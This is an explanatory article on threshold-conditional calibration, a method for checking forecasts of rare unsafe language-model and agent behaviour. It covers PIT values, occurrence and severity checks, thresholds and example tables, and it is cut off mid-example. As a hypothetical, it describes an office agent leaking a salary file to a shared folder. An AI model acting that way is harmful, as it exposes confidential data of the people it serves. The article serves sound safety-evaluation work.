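# Threshold-conditional calibration for estimating the probability of rare unsafe AI behaviour

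## Rare unsafe behaviour, predicted harm distributions and calibration

Threshold-conditional calibration is a statistical check on forecasts of harm. It applies when a forecaster has stated how likely each possible degree of harm is in each test case, and the user mainly cares about outcomes beyond a danger threshold. The check compares forecasts with outcomes only beyond that threshold, and related methods then correct the forecasts there. Researchers developed it for ordinary forecasting problems such as rainfall and wind speed. AI evaluations have the same difficulty with rare outcomes, but more severely, because the behaviour that most worries developers may never appear in testing.

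### Test scale and deployment scale

Before releasing a language model, a developer usually runs it on a set of prompts or tasks and looks for unsafe responses. Such a set usually contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a model does something unsafe once in a million queries. A service that handles a million queries a day should expect one unsafe event a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. At a billion queries a day, the expected number is 1,000. An evaluation of 5,000 queries, with one response to each, has a 0.5% chance of catching an unsafe event. The developer will therefore almost certainly see a clean result, and would still see one 95% of the time if the rate of unsafe behaviour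 were ten times higher.

All of this assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues also make this assumption, and treat a mismatch as a separate way for testing to miss failures.

An average rate also doesn't show which queries carry the risk. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the share of responses that show the unwanted behaviour when the query is sampled many times. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one unsafe response is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Suppose one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1% and all the others have zero. The average is still one in a million, and 5,000 single responses will still almost always look clean. But there is a 39% chance that those 5,000 queries include at least one dangerous query, and sampling that query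 a few hundred times would probably expose it. An estimated probability for each query therefore provides information that a pass or fail result does not.

Threshold-conditional calibration relies on a different graded number, the severity of the outcome.

### Forecasting a severity score

In a hypothetical evaluation, an AI agent carries out office tasks with access to a company's files. After each run, a judge (a model, a program or a person) assigns a severity score Y from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The evaluators have decided in advance that any score above a threshold of t = 80 counts as unsafe. A run that scores above the threshold is called an exceedance.

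Before each run, a forecaster issues a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every possible severity score for that run. Forecasters usually write it as a cumulative distribution function, F(y), the forecast probability that the score will be y or lower. The function for one task might look like this.

| Severity score y | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(y) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.995 | 1 |

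The forecast tail probability for this task, the chance of a score above 80, is 1 − F(80) = 0.02. Averaging these probabilities over a sample of prompts gives an estimate for the whole prompt population. The approach is attractive because the average can be as low as one in a million even if no case in the sample crossed the threshold. Its weakness is that such a sample contains very little evidence that could contradict the forecasts.

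Calibration determines whether to believe the average. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, call a forecast calibrated if nobody could distinguish the observation from a random draw from the predictive distribution. In the office example, if the forecaster gives a 2% chance of an unsafe outcome in each of 1,000 tasks, about 20 of them should turn out unsafe.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast informative. A second forecaster might give 900 of those tasks a 1% chance and the other 100 an 11% chance, which also gives 20 expected exceedances (9 and 11). If exceedances occur at those rates in each group, both forecasters are calibrated, but the second has also shown evaluators which tasks are more likely to produce one. Statisticians call this quality sharpness, meaning how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure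 it without seeing any outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) set out the rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which much of the field still follows.

### PIT values

When a forecaster issues a new distribution for every case, each distribution has only one observed outcome, so it is hard to compare directly with frequencies. The standard solution is the probability integral transform (PIT). The PIT value of a case is F(Y), the percentile of the observed outcome Y within its predictive distribution F. In the office task above, a final score of 50 has a PIT value of 0.90, and a score of 90 has a PIT value of 0.995.

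Correct forecasts give PIT values that are uniform, that is, spread evenly between 0 and 1. To see why, pick any level u, say 0.9. The PIT value is at most 0.9 exactly when the outcome is at or below the score at which F reaches 0.9, which is 50 in the table. If the forecast is correct, the probability of a score of 50 or less is 0.9. For a continuous, strictly increasing F the same step works at every level:

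Pr(F(Y) ≤ u) = Pr(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

This holds for any shape of F, so PIT values are uniform even if each case has a different distribution. An evaluator can therefore pool thousands of unlike cases in one histogram and check whether it is flat.

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, used this fact to build a general method of forecast evaluation, with financial risk management in mind. They also showed that when the forecast is wrong, the density of the PIT values at any point is the true density of the outcome divided by the forecast density. Suppose the forecaster always puts 2% of the probability above 80, but 5% of outcomes land there. The top 2% of the PIT scale then contains 5% of the cases, and the histogram there is on average 2.5 times as high as it would be if the forecast were correct.

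The proof requires a continuous score, but many judges use a scale with only a few points. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe the usual remedy, which is to randomise the PIT value. If F(3) = 0.90 and F(4) = 0.97 on a five-point scale and the outcome is 4, the evaluator draws the PIT value at random between 0.90 and 0.97.

Uniform PIT values do not prove that a forecast is correct. Gneiting and colleagues showed this by simulating four weather forecasters. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a mean from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. The first forecaster knew the mean and issued the true distribution. The second ignored the mean and always issued the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The third, the "unfocused" forecaster, mixed the true distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random.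 The fourth handed each forecast to one of three students, each wrong in a different way. All four PIT histograms were essentially flat. The long-run forecaster is calibrated but not sharp. The unfocused forecaster is biased in every round, but its upward and downward errors cancel when the rounds are pooled.

Because of this cancellation, an evaluator cannot take a flat histogram over all cases as evidence about the unsafe ones. The exceedances may be 2% of the sample or far less, so the histogram can look flat even when there are errors among them.

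### Occurrence and severity

A forecast can go wrong about unsafe outcomes in two separate ways. It can misjudge how often they happen, and it can misjudge how bad they are when they do. For any score y above the threshold t, the tail probability splits accordingly:

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(Y > t) × Pr(Y > y, given Y > t).

In the office task, the forecast chance of passing 80 is 0.02 and the forecast chance of passing 90 is 0.005, so the forecast implies that a quarter of outcomes that pass 80 also pass 90. If 6% of outcomes actually pass 80 and a quarter of those pass 90, the forecaster was right about severity but underestimated occurrence by a factor of three. If 2% pass 80 but half of those pass 90, the forecaster was right about occurrence but underestimated severity, and outcomes that pass 90 are twice as common as forecast.

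For severity, the equivalent of the PIT value is the excess PIT value, which is the percentile of an exceedance within the part of the predictive distribution beyond the threshold: (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)). For a score of 90 this is (0.995 − 0.98) / 0.02 = 0.75. When the severity forecasts are right, the excess PIT values are uniform for the same reason that ordinary PIT values are. Threshold-conditional calibration combines occurrence calibration and severity calibration at one fixed threshold.

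The sample provides much more evidence about occurrence than about severity. Every case either crosses the threshold or does not, so all of them can be used to estimate occurrence, but only exceedances can be used to estimate severity. In a sample of 5,000 cases, there are about 100 exceedances if the rate is 2%, and about five if it is one in a thousand.

### Safety margins and the sign convention

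For some safety measurements, such as a robot's distance from the nearest person, low values are unsafe, so the dangerous part of the distribution is the lower tail. Changing the sign of the measurement moves the dangerous part to the upper tail, so papers on "lower-tail" calibration treat the same problem, though they can look as if they treat a different one. If M is the distance in centimetres and anything under 50 is unsafe, then Y = −M is a severity score with threshold t = −50, and M < 50 is the same event as Y > −50.

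Reversing the sign of the scale changes a percentile p to 1 − p. Suppose the forecast gives a 2% chance of a distance under 50 cm and a 0.5% chance of one under 40 cm, and the robot comes to 40 cm. The PIT value is 0.005 on the margin scale and 0.995 on the severity scale. Within the unsafe region, the percentile changes from 0.25 to 0.75. The probability of an unsafe outcome is 2% on both scales.

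Pion and Vazquez (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Lower-Tail Calibration of Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization*, calibrate forecasts below a low threshold because they are searching for the minimum of a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate. Low values are desirable in their problem, but the same mathematics applies to predicted harm with the sign changed.

### From PIT checks to tail recalibration

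Forecasters had long known that extremes need separate attention, but a general theory of calibration for them came only with *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025), which set out the split into occurrence and severity and applied it to European rainfall forecasts. Its definitions describe what happens as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome. The paper is about checking forecasts, not correcting them. Allen and colleagues write that "Tail re-calibration methods currently do not exist", and attribute this largely to a lack of tools for judging the results.

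A few weeks later, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, restated the definition at a fixed threshold, which is the form an evaluator with a predefined danger level needs. They added a penalty for tail errors when training models to forecast UK wind speeds. This improved forecasts of extreme winds but worsened calibration for ordinary winds.

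Methods that correct finished forecasts without retraining followed in 2026. In March, Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026) presented corrections that vary with the input and can give extra weight to the tails, in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, and tested them on tropical cyclone intensity. Pion and Vazquez's optimisation method came out in May. In October, Wessel and Allen (2026) corrected forecasts separately within chosen ranges of the outcome, in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, and applied the method to regression benchmarks and electricity prices. Shahroudi and Kull (2026) introduced PostTail in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*. It corrects occurrence and severity above one fixed threshold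 and leaves the relative probabilities below it unchanged. They tested it on synthetic data and eight standard regression datasets.

The terminology is not yet standard. Wessel and Allen use the term "outcome-conditional calibration", while Wessel and colleagues describe forecasts as "probabilistically tail calibrated" at a threshold.

Threshold calibration, the subject of *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), is different from threshold-conditional calibration. It is meant for people who act on whether a forecast crosses a cutoff, such as a hospital that books a new patient if a current one will probably leave within three days. The hospital wants to know in advance the average loss from its booking rule. Sahoo and colleagues proved that the forecasts predict this loss correctly, for every rule and loss of this kind, if and only if PIT values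 are uniform within every group of cases that a cutoff on the forecast picks out. In the office example, one such group would be all tasks to which the forecaster gave at least a 5% chance of a score above 80, including those that ended up scoring lower. Threshold-conditional calibration instead selects tasks by their outcome, so it would look at every task that did score above 80. Threshold calibration also has to hold at all thresholds at once.

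As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply threshold-conditional calibration to predicted harm from language models, though one could easily go unnoticed in such a young literature. Several papers come close. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method for estimating the probability that a model produces harmful output. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) includes, as a baseline, a linear correction to forecasts of tail risk. This correction is fitted after training, but it adjusts a forecast of the highest risk score in a set of tasks rather than a whole distribution for each case.

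*ProbGuard* (2026) comes closest to ordinary calibration practice. It predicts a safety risk from the early part of a model's response and compares the prediction with a target built from the model's output distribution. One of its two measures sorts predictions into ten equally wide bins and compares the average prediction with the average target in each bin. This is a reasonable test for risks of 20% or 60%, but it is too coarse for rare events because predicted risks of one in a million and one in twenty fall into the same bin.

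## Choosing the outcome, the threshold and the forecast

A statement such as "0.1% of cases end in an unsafe outcome" depends on what counts as a case, which prompts the cases came from, how a judge scored them and which scores count as unsafe. Any of these choices can change the probability severalfold. Evaluators should make these choices before scoring any data, because anyone who has seen the outcomes can easily drift towards choices that make the forecasts look good.

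### The unit and the prompt population

The unit is whatever receives one severity score. It may be a single response, a conversation, or an agent's whole attempt at a task (an episode). Single responses take the least effort to score, but some harm builds up over several steps. An agent that copies a salary file to a shared folder and later posts a link to the folder has leaked the file, but a judge who saw only one of those steps might consider it safe. A sensible default is the smallest unit that contains the whole harm.

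A failure rate measured for one unit, such as a step, doesn't apply to another, such as an episode. If each of the 50 steps in an episode had an independent 0.01% chance of failure, about 0.5% of episodes would contain a failure.

An evaluator also has to decide which parts of a response to judge. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, judged both the final answer and the reasoning that open models print before it, because a model can give harmful help while reasoning and then refuse. They also switched the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8%. The reasoning mode and sampling settings are therefore part of what an evaluator measures, and the description of the outcome should include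 them.

The prompt population needs the same care. A sample of real user traffic gives a rate directly relevant to deployment, but may produce hardly any unsafe events. A benchmark of harmful requests produces more, but its rate applies only to requests of that kind. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated artificial prompts from random numbers, using the token embeddings of a second language model. This gave them an exactly reproducible distribution for comparing models. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with the choice of second model, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as deployment rates.

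### Randomness over prompts and over repeated outputs

Outcomes in an evaluation vary because prompts differ and because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Each prompt has its own predictive distribution, which covers the variation between the model's outputs to that prompt, and differences between prompts appear as differences between these distributions.

Evaluators can remove the randomness in outputs by making the model always choose its most probable next token (greedy decoding), as Eshra and colleagues did. The probability then refers to prompts alone. But greedy decoding can hide a lot of risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful greedy responses to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. After 10,000 sampled responses to each query, 74% of the queries had produced at least one harmful response.

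With a fixed budget, evaluators must choose between more prompts and more outputs per prompt. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a formula for benchmark accuracy that works equally well for an unsafe rate. Let μ be the average unsafe probability over the prompt population and σ² the variance of that probability between prompts. With n prompts and k outputs for each, the variance of the estimated rate is

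(μ − μ² − σ²) / (nk) + σ² / n.

Sampling more outputs per prompt shrinks only the first term. Suppose one prompt in ten has a 10% chance of an unsafe output and the others have none, so that μ = 0.01 and σ² = 0.0009. One output for each of 10,000 prompts gives a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, the same standard error requires 100 outputs per prompt, or 100,000 in all.

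Repeated outputs are more useful for finding dangerous prompts than for estimating the overall unsafe rate. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 benchmark prompts through Qwen 2.5 7B, once with 5 outputs per prompt and again, in a separate run, with 150. The overall unsafe rate was nearly the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe output doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

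### The severity score and the threshold

Some severity scores come from simple measurement. Eshra and colleagues measured wasteful behaviour by counting the tokens in a response, which gives a fine scale and requires no judgement. Harm usually has to be rated by a judge, and judges tend to use few levels. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI study, human reviewers rated responses from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). Higher ratings mean safer responses, so their sign must be reversed before they can serve as severity scores.

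A judge may use only a few levels of a long scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared language models as judges of mathematical solutions on a scale from 1 to 10. Two judges from the GPT-OSS family used much of the scale, while the Qwen judges put most scores close to 10. If a harm judge also put most scores near the top, a threshold there would separate cases that the judge could hardly tell apart. It helps to look at a judge's scores on some practice cases before choosing the scale, and to leave those cases out of the evaluation.

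The threshold should mark a level of harm that matters for a decision, such as whether to release the model. Shahroudi and Kull require users to fix it before fitting any correction, and their method needs a new fit for every threshold. If evaluators instead try thresholds of 75, 80, 85 and 90 and keep the one at which forecasts and outcomes agree best, the reported agreement will be too favourable, because with only a handful of exceedances at each, one threshold will probably look good by luck. Lowering the threshold to collect more exceedances also changes the question, since the resulting probability refers to milder outcomes.

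In their experiments on standard datasets, Shahroudi and Kull set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training outcomes. This guarantees plenty of exceedances and is reasonable for testing a method. It would be a poor choice for a safety evaluation, because about 10% of the training cases would count as unsafe however safe the model was.

### Where a predicted harm distribution can come from

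The most direct way to get a forecast is to run the model many times on each task, score every run, and use the spread of scores as the forecast for one further run, which must not be among those already used. If the scores are continuous and the forecast consists of 20 earlier runs, the next run has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all of them, yet the forecast gives that event a probability of zero. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) uses this type of forecast as an example. Such a forecast gives the right probabilities on average over repeated samples, but its individual forecasts are not calibrated. If all 20 scores fall below the threshold, a method like Shahroudi and Kull's also has no predicted tail to correct.

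A prior distribution avoids estimates of zero but can introduce a larger error. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a Beta distribution for each prompt's probability of a given behaviour and updates it after every run. With a uniform prior and no unsafe result in 20 runs, the mean of the updated distribution is 1/22, or 4.5%. If the true rate is 0.05%, that estimate is about 90 times too high. Repeated sampling suits behaviour that appears in at least a few per cent of runs, and rarer behaviour requires far more runs.

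A regression model can do better with rare events because it pools information across prompts. There is some evidence that features of a prompt predict failure. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the text and embeddings of prompts, using only the results of the five-output run, then ranked the 4,923 prompts that had shown no failure in that run. In the highest-ranked tenth, 40.8% went on to fail at least once in 150 outputs, compared with 16.0% of the whole group. They used the scores only for ranking, not as calibrated probabilities.

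*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, comes closer to predicting a full distribution. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown value from the values at similar inputs and gives a normal distribution for each prediction. The inputs are prompts, the value can be the severity of an error, and the model gives the probability that this value passes a threshold.

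Such a probability can be misleading as a forecast for one run, because the Gaussian process describes uncertainty about a prompt's underlying score, and individual scores scatter around it. If the predicted score is 50, with a standard deviation of 10 for the underlying score and 15 for the scatter, the underlying score has a 0.13% probability of exceeding 80. A single observed score has a 4.8% probability of exceeding 80, because the combined standard deviation is about 18. Calibration against observed scores should use the second probability. Both probabilities assume a normal distribution far from the mean, where there are few data to support it.

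Quantile regression predicts chosen percentiles directly, so it doesn't need to assume a normal distribution. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a version with 11 percentiles as a baseline for predicting whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. For a task with a 0.05% chance of exceeding the threshold, the useful percentiles would all lie above the 99.95th, and fitting them would require very many cases.

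Other recent work predicts judges' verdicts but does not give a distribution for a run that has not yet happened. *RPRA* (2026) has models predict which of three grades a judge will give to a future response. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) predicts the average score from the prompt alone, but an average of 30 could come from steady scores of 30 or from a mixture of zeros and hundreds. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), before answering a question, models predicted the harm score from 1 to 5 that an evaluator would give them. The researchers asked for each prediction ten times and reported the most common one. One could treat the ten predictions as a rough distribution, but its probabilities would all be multiples of 10%.

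Existing methods can estimate a distribution over score levels for a finished response. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) takes a judge's probability for each rating from its rating-token probabilities and compares the resulting distribution with the spread of human ratings. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) does the same, except that it samples the judge repeatedly when the judge reasons first. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) predicts a normal distribution for the human score from the judge's score. These distributions express uncertainty about how to score one existing response, but a forecast made before the run also has to account for the different responses the model might give.

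Evaluators can also carry forecasts over from an earlier model, which uses the fewest resources. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes using an older version's results as the prior for a newer one, and Huang and colleagues build their Gaussian process partly from other models' results. They had to use only models that behave like the one under test, and their system gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) measured how well older models' results predict a new model's benchmark scores. For DeepSeek-R1, the median error was 22.9% with one of its own scores known and 5.1% with ten known. Rates of rare harm are probably harder to predict from older models than benchmark scores are, since developers often train a new version specifically to remove the failures they found in the old one.

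For events as rare as one in a thousand, the most practical choice is probably a regression that uses earlier models' results and some runs of the current model. Its tail will depend largely on assumptions, so it needs checking.

### Yes/no labels and coarse scores

Many safety evaluations record only whether an outcome was harmful. *ForeSight* (2026), for example, uses a model's internal state after the first token to predict a yes/no harm label for the finished response. Such labels are enough to check occurrence calibration, by comparing the forecast probability of a "yes" with how often "yes" occurs. They can't be used to check severity calibration, because every exceedance has the same value, however severe the harm was.

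A yes/no label can miss changes in how harmful unsafe responses are. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* graded the harm in unsafe responses and found that a new training method moved them from more severe categories to less severe ones.

Scores with a few levels fall in between. In the Llama experiment above, the judge gave one of five scores (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1), and 0.75 or more counted as harmful. Suppose a forecast has F(0.5) = 0.98 and F(0.75) = 0.995. The ordinary excess PIT value is 0.75 for an outcome of 0.75 and 1 for an outcome of 1. No exceedance can have a PIT value below 0.75, so even a perfect forecast seems to underestimate severity.

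The randomised PIT value from the previous section fixes this, and Resin and colleagues give its general formula:

Z = F(Y−) + U × (F(Y) − F(Y−)),

where F(Y−) is the forecast probability of a score strictly below Y, and U is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To obtain the excess version, subtract F(t) from Z and divide by 1 − F(t), with t = 0.5 in this case. An outcome of 0.75 now gives a value drawn evenly between 0 and 0.75, and an outcome of 1 gives a value between 0.75 and 1. If the forecast is right, three-quarters of exceedances score 0.75, and the values are uniform. With only two levels above the threshold, however, the check can reveal only whether the forecast splits exceedances correctly between them.

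Randomised values change with every draw, which is awkward when there are few exceedances. An alternative is to spread each case evenly over its interval, so that an outcome of 0.75 adds a third of a case to each of the first three quarters of the scale. The documentation of *pit_histogram_sample*, a software function for count data, describes a non-randomised histogram of this kind and credits Czado, Gneiting and Held. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) builds formal tests on another non-randomised transform.

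Double PIT calibration keeps the uneven values of F(Y) and compares their distribution with the one they would have if the forecasts were correct. Resin and colleagues extend it from count data to all numerical outcomes and prove that, for discrete scores, a forecast can pass this check and fail the randomised one, or the reverse.

Evaluators can also make the score finer by averaging. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages eight scores from the same judge, and *TrustJudge* (2025) takes the average of the judge's probability distribution over levels. Averaging changes the outcome as well as its resolution, so evaluators have to set the threshold for the averaged score. For example, if a judge gives a response 1 half the time and 0.25 otherwise, the average is 0.625, which is below the 0.75 cutoff even though the judge calls the response harmful half the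 time.

### Dividing the cases

The cases are split into a training set for fitting the forecaster, a calibration sample for fitting the recalibration maps, and a test set for checking the corrected forecasts. Using the same cases twice would hide errors, because the forecaster and the maps usually perform better on the cases used to fit them than on new ones. Shahroudi and Kull used about 72% of cases for training, 18% for calibration and 10% for testing. Larger calibration and test shares may be needed for rare events, since a small share may contain hardly any exceedances.

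Randomly dividing individual outputs into training and test sets is not safe if some of them share a prompt or a purpose, because the forecaster could then match test cases to its training data. Broadwater and Broadwater kept all prompts with the same intent together when they divided their data. For agents, this would mean keeping repeated runs and reworded versions of one task in the same set.

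### An example with 20,000 episodes

The rest of the discussion uses the office agent from the previous section as an invented example, with the same severity scale of 0 to 100 and the same threshold of t = 80. The unit is one episode, and each episode has a different task. The population is the mix of tasks that the company expects to give the agent. A regression model trained on other episodes makes the forecasts. The calibration sample has 20,000 episodes, and a separate test set is held out.

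The forecaster sorts tasks into two groups. It assigns a 0.05% chance of exceedance to routine tasks, such as formatting a report, and a 1.05% chance to hazardous tasks, such as changing who can open confidential files.

| Tasks | Episodes | Forecast chance | Expected exceedances | Observed exceedances | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 19,000 | 0.05% | 9.5 | 12 | 0.063% |
| Hazardous | 1,000 | 1.05% | 10.5 | 38 | 3.8% |
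| All | 20,000 | 0.10% | 20 | 50 | 0.25% |

Overall, unsafe outcomes were 2.5 times as common as forecast, but the ratio was about 1.3 for routine tasks and about 3.6 for hazardous tasks. Multiplying every forecast by 2.5 would correct the total for this mix of tasks, but would leave forecasts too high for routine tasks and too low for hazardous ones.

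## Checking calibration over the whole distribution and beyond the threshold

In the office example, unsafe outcomes were 2.5 times as common as forecast. An evaluator who ran only the standard calibration checks on the same 20,000 episodes would probably miss this, because those checks weight every episode equally and only 50 were unsafe.

### Global checks

Calibration checks usually start with a histogram of PIT values, which should be flat. Gneiting and colleagues find that 10 or 20 bins are generally enough. A hump in the middle means the predictive distributions are too wide, a U shape often means they are too narrow, and a slope means they are biased.

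With 20,000 episodes and ten bins, a calibrated forecaster should get about 2,000 episodes per bin, with a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 42. The threshold of 80 is above the 98th percentile of every forecast in the example, so all 50 exceedances fall in the top bin, compared with the 20 implied by the forecasts. If the forecasts are otherwise correct, the top bin will hold just under 2,030 episodes, a surplus well within chance variation.

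Narrower bins help only a little. The top 1% of the PIT scale should hold about 200 episodes, and a surplus of 30 is about two standard deviations. In a histogram with 100 bins, around five bins will be that far off by chance. In addition, most episodes in the top bin are safe. A routine task has a PIT value above 0.99 whenever its score is high for a routine task, but its score passes 80 only if its PIT value is above 0.9995.

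The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which doesn't use bins, is the largest gap at any level u between u and the share of PIT values at or below u. The 30 surplus exceedances create a gap of about 30/20,000, or 0.0015. With 20,000 cases, a test at the 5% level rejects uniformity only when the gap reaches about 0.0096, which would take roughly 190 surplus exceedances. A PIT reliability diagram plots the same shares as a curve that should follow the diagonal. On a plot 10 cm high, the office agent's curve would deviate from the diagonal by about 0.15 mm.

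An ordinary reliability diagram is closer to what the evaluator needs, because it covers a single event, such as a score above 80. It groups cases by their forecast probability and compares the average forecast in each group with the observed frequency. But ten equally wide groups are as coarse here as in *ProbGuard*. All 20,000 episodes fall in the lowest group, so the diagram has a single point, at a forecast of 0.1% and a frequency of 0.25%, which appears to lie on the diagonal.

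### Opposite errors that cancel

More data would eventually reveal the surplus in the office example. Other tail errors leave the PIT histogram flat no matter how many cases there are, as the "unfocused" weather forecaster's errors did. Allen and colleagues give an example of such an error that can be worked out by hand.

The outcome is always uniform between 0 and 1. In each round the forecaster tosses a coin. On heads the forecast is a uniform distribution from −1 to 1, which is too low, and on tails it is a uniform distribution from 0 to 2, which is too high. An outcome y has a PIT value of (y + 1)/2 on heads and y/2 on tails. The heads rounds therefore spread evenly over the upper half of the histogram and the tails rounds over the lower half, so the pooled histogram is flat even though every forecast is wrong.

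Now suppose that outcomes above 0.9 are unsafe. Their true probability is 10%, but the forecast probability is 5% on heads and 55% on tails, so the average forecast is 30%, three times too high. The severity forecast is also wrong on tails. It spreads exceedances from 0.9 to 2, but no outcome is above 1, so no excess PIT value can be higher than 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. On heads, the excess PIT values are uniform. Over both cases, about 55% of exceedances have an excess PIT value below 0.09, compared with 9% for a correct forecast.

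The original version with normal distributions is just as hard to detect with global checks. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the unfocused forecaster's 50% and 90% prediction intervals contained 50.1% and 90.1% of outcomes, compared with 51.2% and 90.0% for the ideal forecaster. Comparing the average forecast probability with the observed frequency at every possible score did expose the unfocused forecaster. For example, about 1.7% of outcomes are above 3, but the average forecast probability of such outcomes is 2.9%. Making this comparison at a single danger threshold checks occurrence calibration.

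### Tail checks

The ordinary PIT values of the exceedances alone can't show whether forecasts of unsafe outcomes are calibrated, because high outcomes tend to have high PIT values even when the forecasts are perfect. Allen, Bhend and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated ideal forecaster in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate probabilistic forecasts*. The histogram of all 100,000 PIT values was flat, but the histogram for outcomes above the threshold was heavily skewed. A forecaster judged only on the cases that ended badly would do best by always predicting disaster, a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

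The excess PIT value avoids this problem because it compares each exceedance only with the part of its own forecast beyond the threshold. It can therefore rank two exceedances in the opposite order from their PIT values. In the office example, a routine exceedance with a PIT value of 0.9996 has an excess PIT value of (0.9996 − 0.9995)/0.0005 = 0.2, so it was mild for an unsafe outcome on that task. A hazardous exceedance with a lower PIT value of 0.9979 has an excess PIT value of (0.9979 − 0.9895)/0.0105 = 0.8, so it was severe by the standard of its forecast.

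Excess PIT values contain no information about how often exceedances happen, so the evaluator also needs the occurrence ratio, which divides the number of exceedances m by the number the forecasts implied:

occurrence ratio = m / Σ(1 − Fᵢ(t)).

The sum runs over all n cases, including the safe ones. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts underestimated how often unsafe outcomes happen, and a ratio below 1 means they overestimated it.

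Allen and colleagues combine both checks in one curve. With Z for the excess PIT value, the curve at each level u between 0 and 1 is

R(u) = (number of exceedances with Z ≤ u) / Σ(1 − Fᵢ(t)).

R(u) is the occurrence ratio multiplied by the share of exceedances with an excess PIT value of u or less. If the forecasts are calibrated for both occurrence and severity, the plot of R(u) against u follows the diagonal. R(1) equals the occurrence ratio. If the threshold is so low that every outcome exceeds it, the plot becomes the ordinary PIT reliability diagram.

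The combined curve summarises calibration well but doesn't identify the cause of miscalibration. A curve below the diagonal can mean that there were too few exceedances, or that there were enough but they were worse than forecast. It therefore helps to check the occurrence ratio and the excess PIT values separately as well.

| Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Occurrence ratio above 1, excess PIT values uniform | Unsafe outcomes are more common than forecast, but no worse when they happen |
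| Occurrence ratio near 1, excess PIT values crowded towards 1 | Unsafe outcomes are as common as forecast, but worse (the forecast tail is too light) |
| Occurrence ratio near 1, excess PIT values crowded towards 0 | Unsafe outcomes are as common as forecast, but milder (the forecast tail is too heavy) |
| Excess PIT values crowded at both ends | Exceedances vary more in severity than forecast, possibly because different groups have opposite errors |
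| Occurrence ratio near 1 overall, but far from 1 in some groups | Errors cancel between groups |

Allen, Bhend and colleagues produced the two crowded patterns in a simulation with a million outcomes from a logistic distribution, about 25,000 of which passed the threshold. They compared three forecasts with the same mean and variance as the outcomes. The excess PIT values were uniform for the logistic forecast, crowded towards 1 for a normal forecast and crowded towards 0 for a Student's t forecast with five degrees of freedom. All three predicted occurrence almost equally well, so a check of occurrence alone would have missed these differences.

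### Why neither condition is enough alone

A tail that is wrong by a constant factor passes the severity check. If the forecast is ten times too low at every score above 80, the tail still has the right shape, so the excess PIT values are uniform. The error shows up only in the occurrence ratio, which is 10. Allen and colleagues point out that the factor can be arbitrarily large or small without affecting severity calibration.

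For the opposite case, they describe a "misinformed" forecaster, who gets the overall frequency of exceedances right at every threshold but knows nothing about individual cases. Each round draws two rates, Δ₁ and Δ₂, independently from the same distribution. The outcome Y follows an exponential distribution with rate Δ₁, so Pr(Y > t) = exp(−Δ₁t), and a lower rate makes large outcomes more likely. The forecaster uses the same formula with Δ₂, which is unrelated to the outcome. Because both rates have the same distribution, the average forecast probability matches the true frequency at every threshold.

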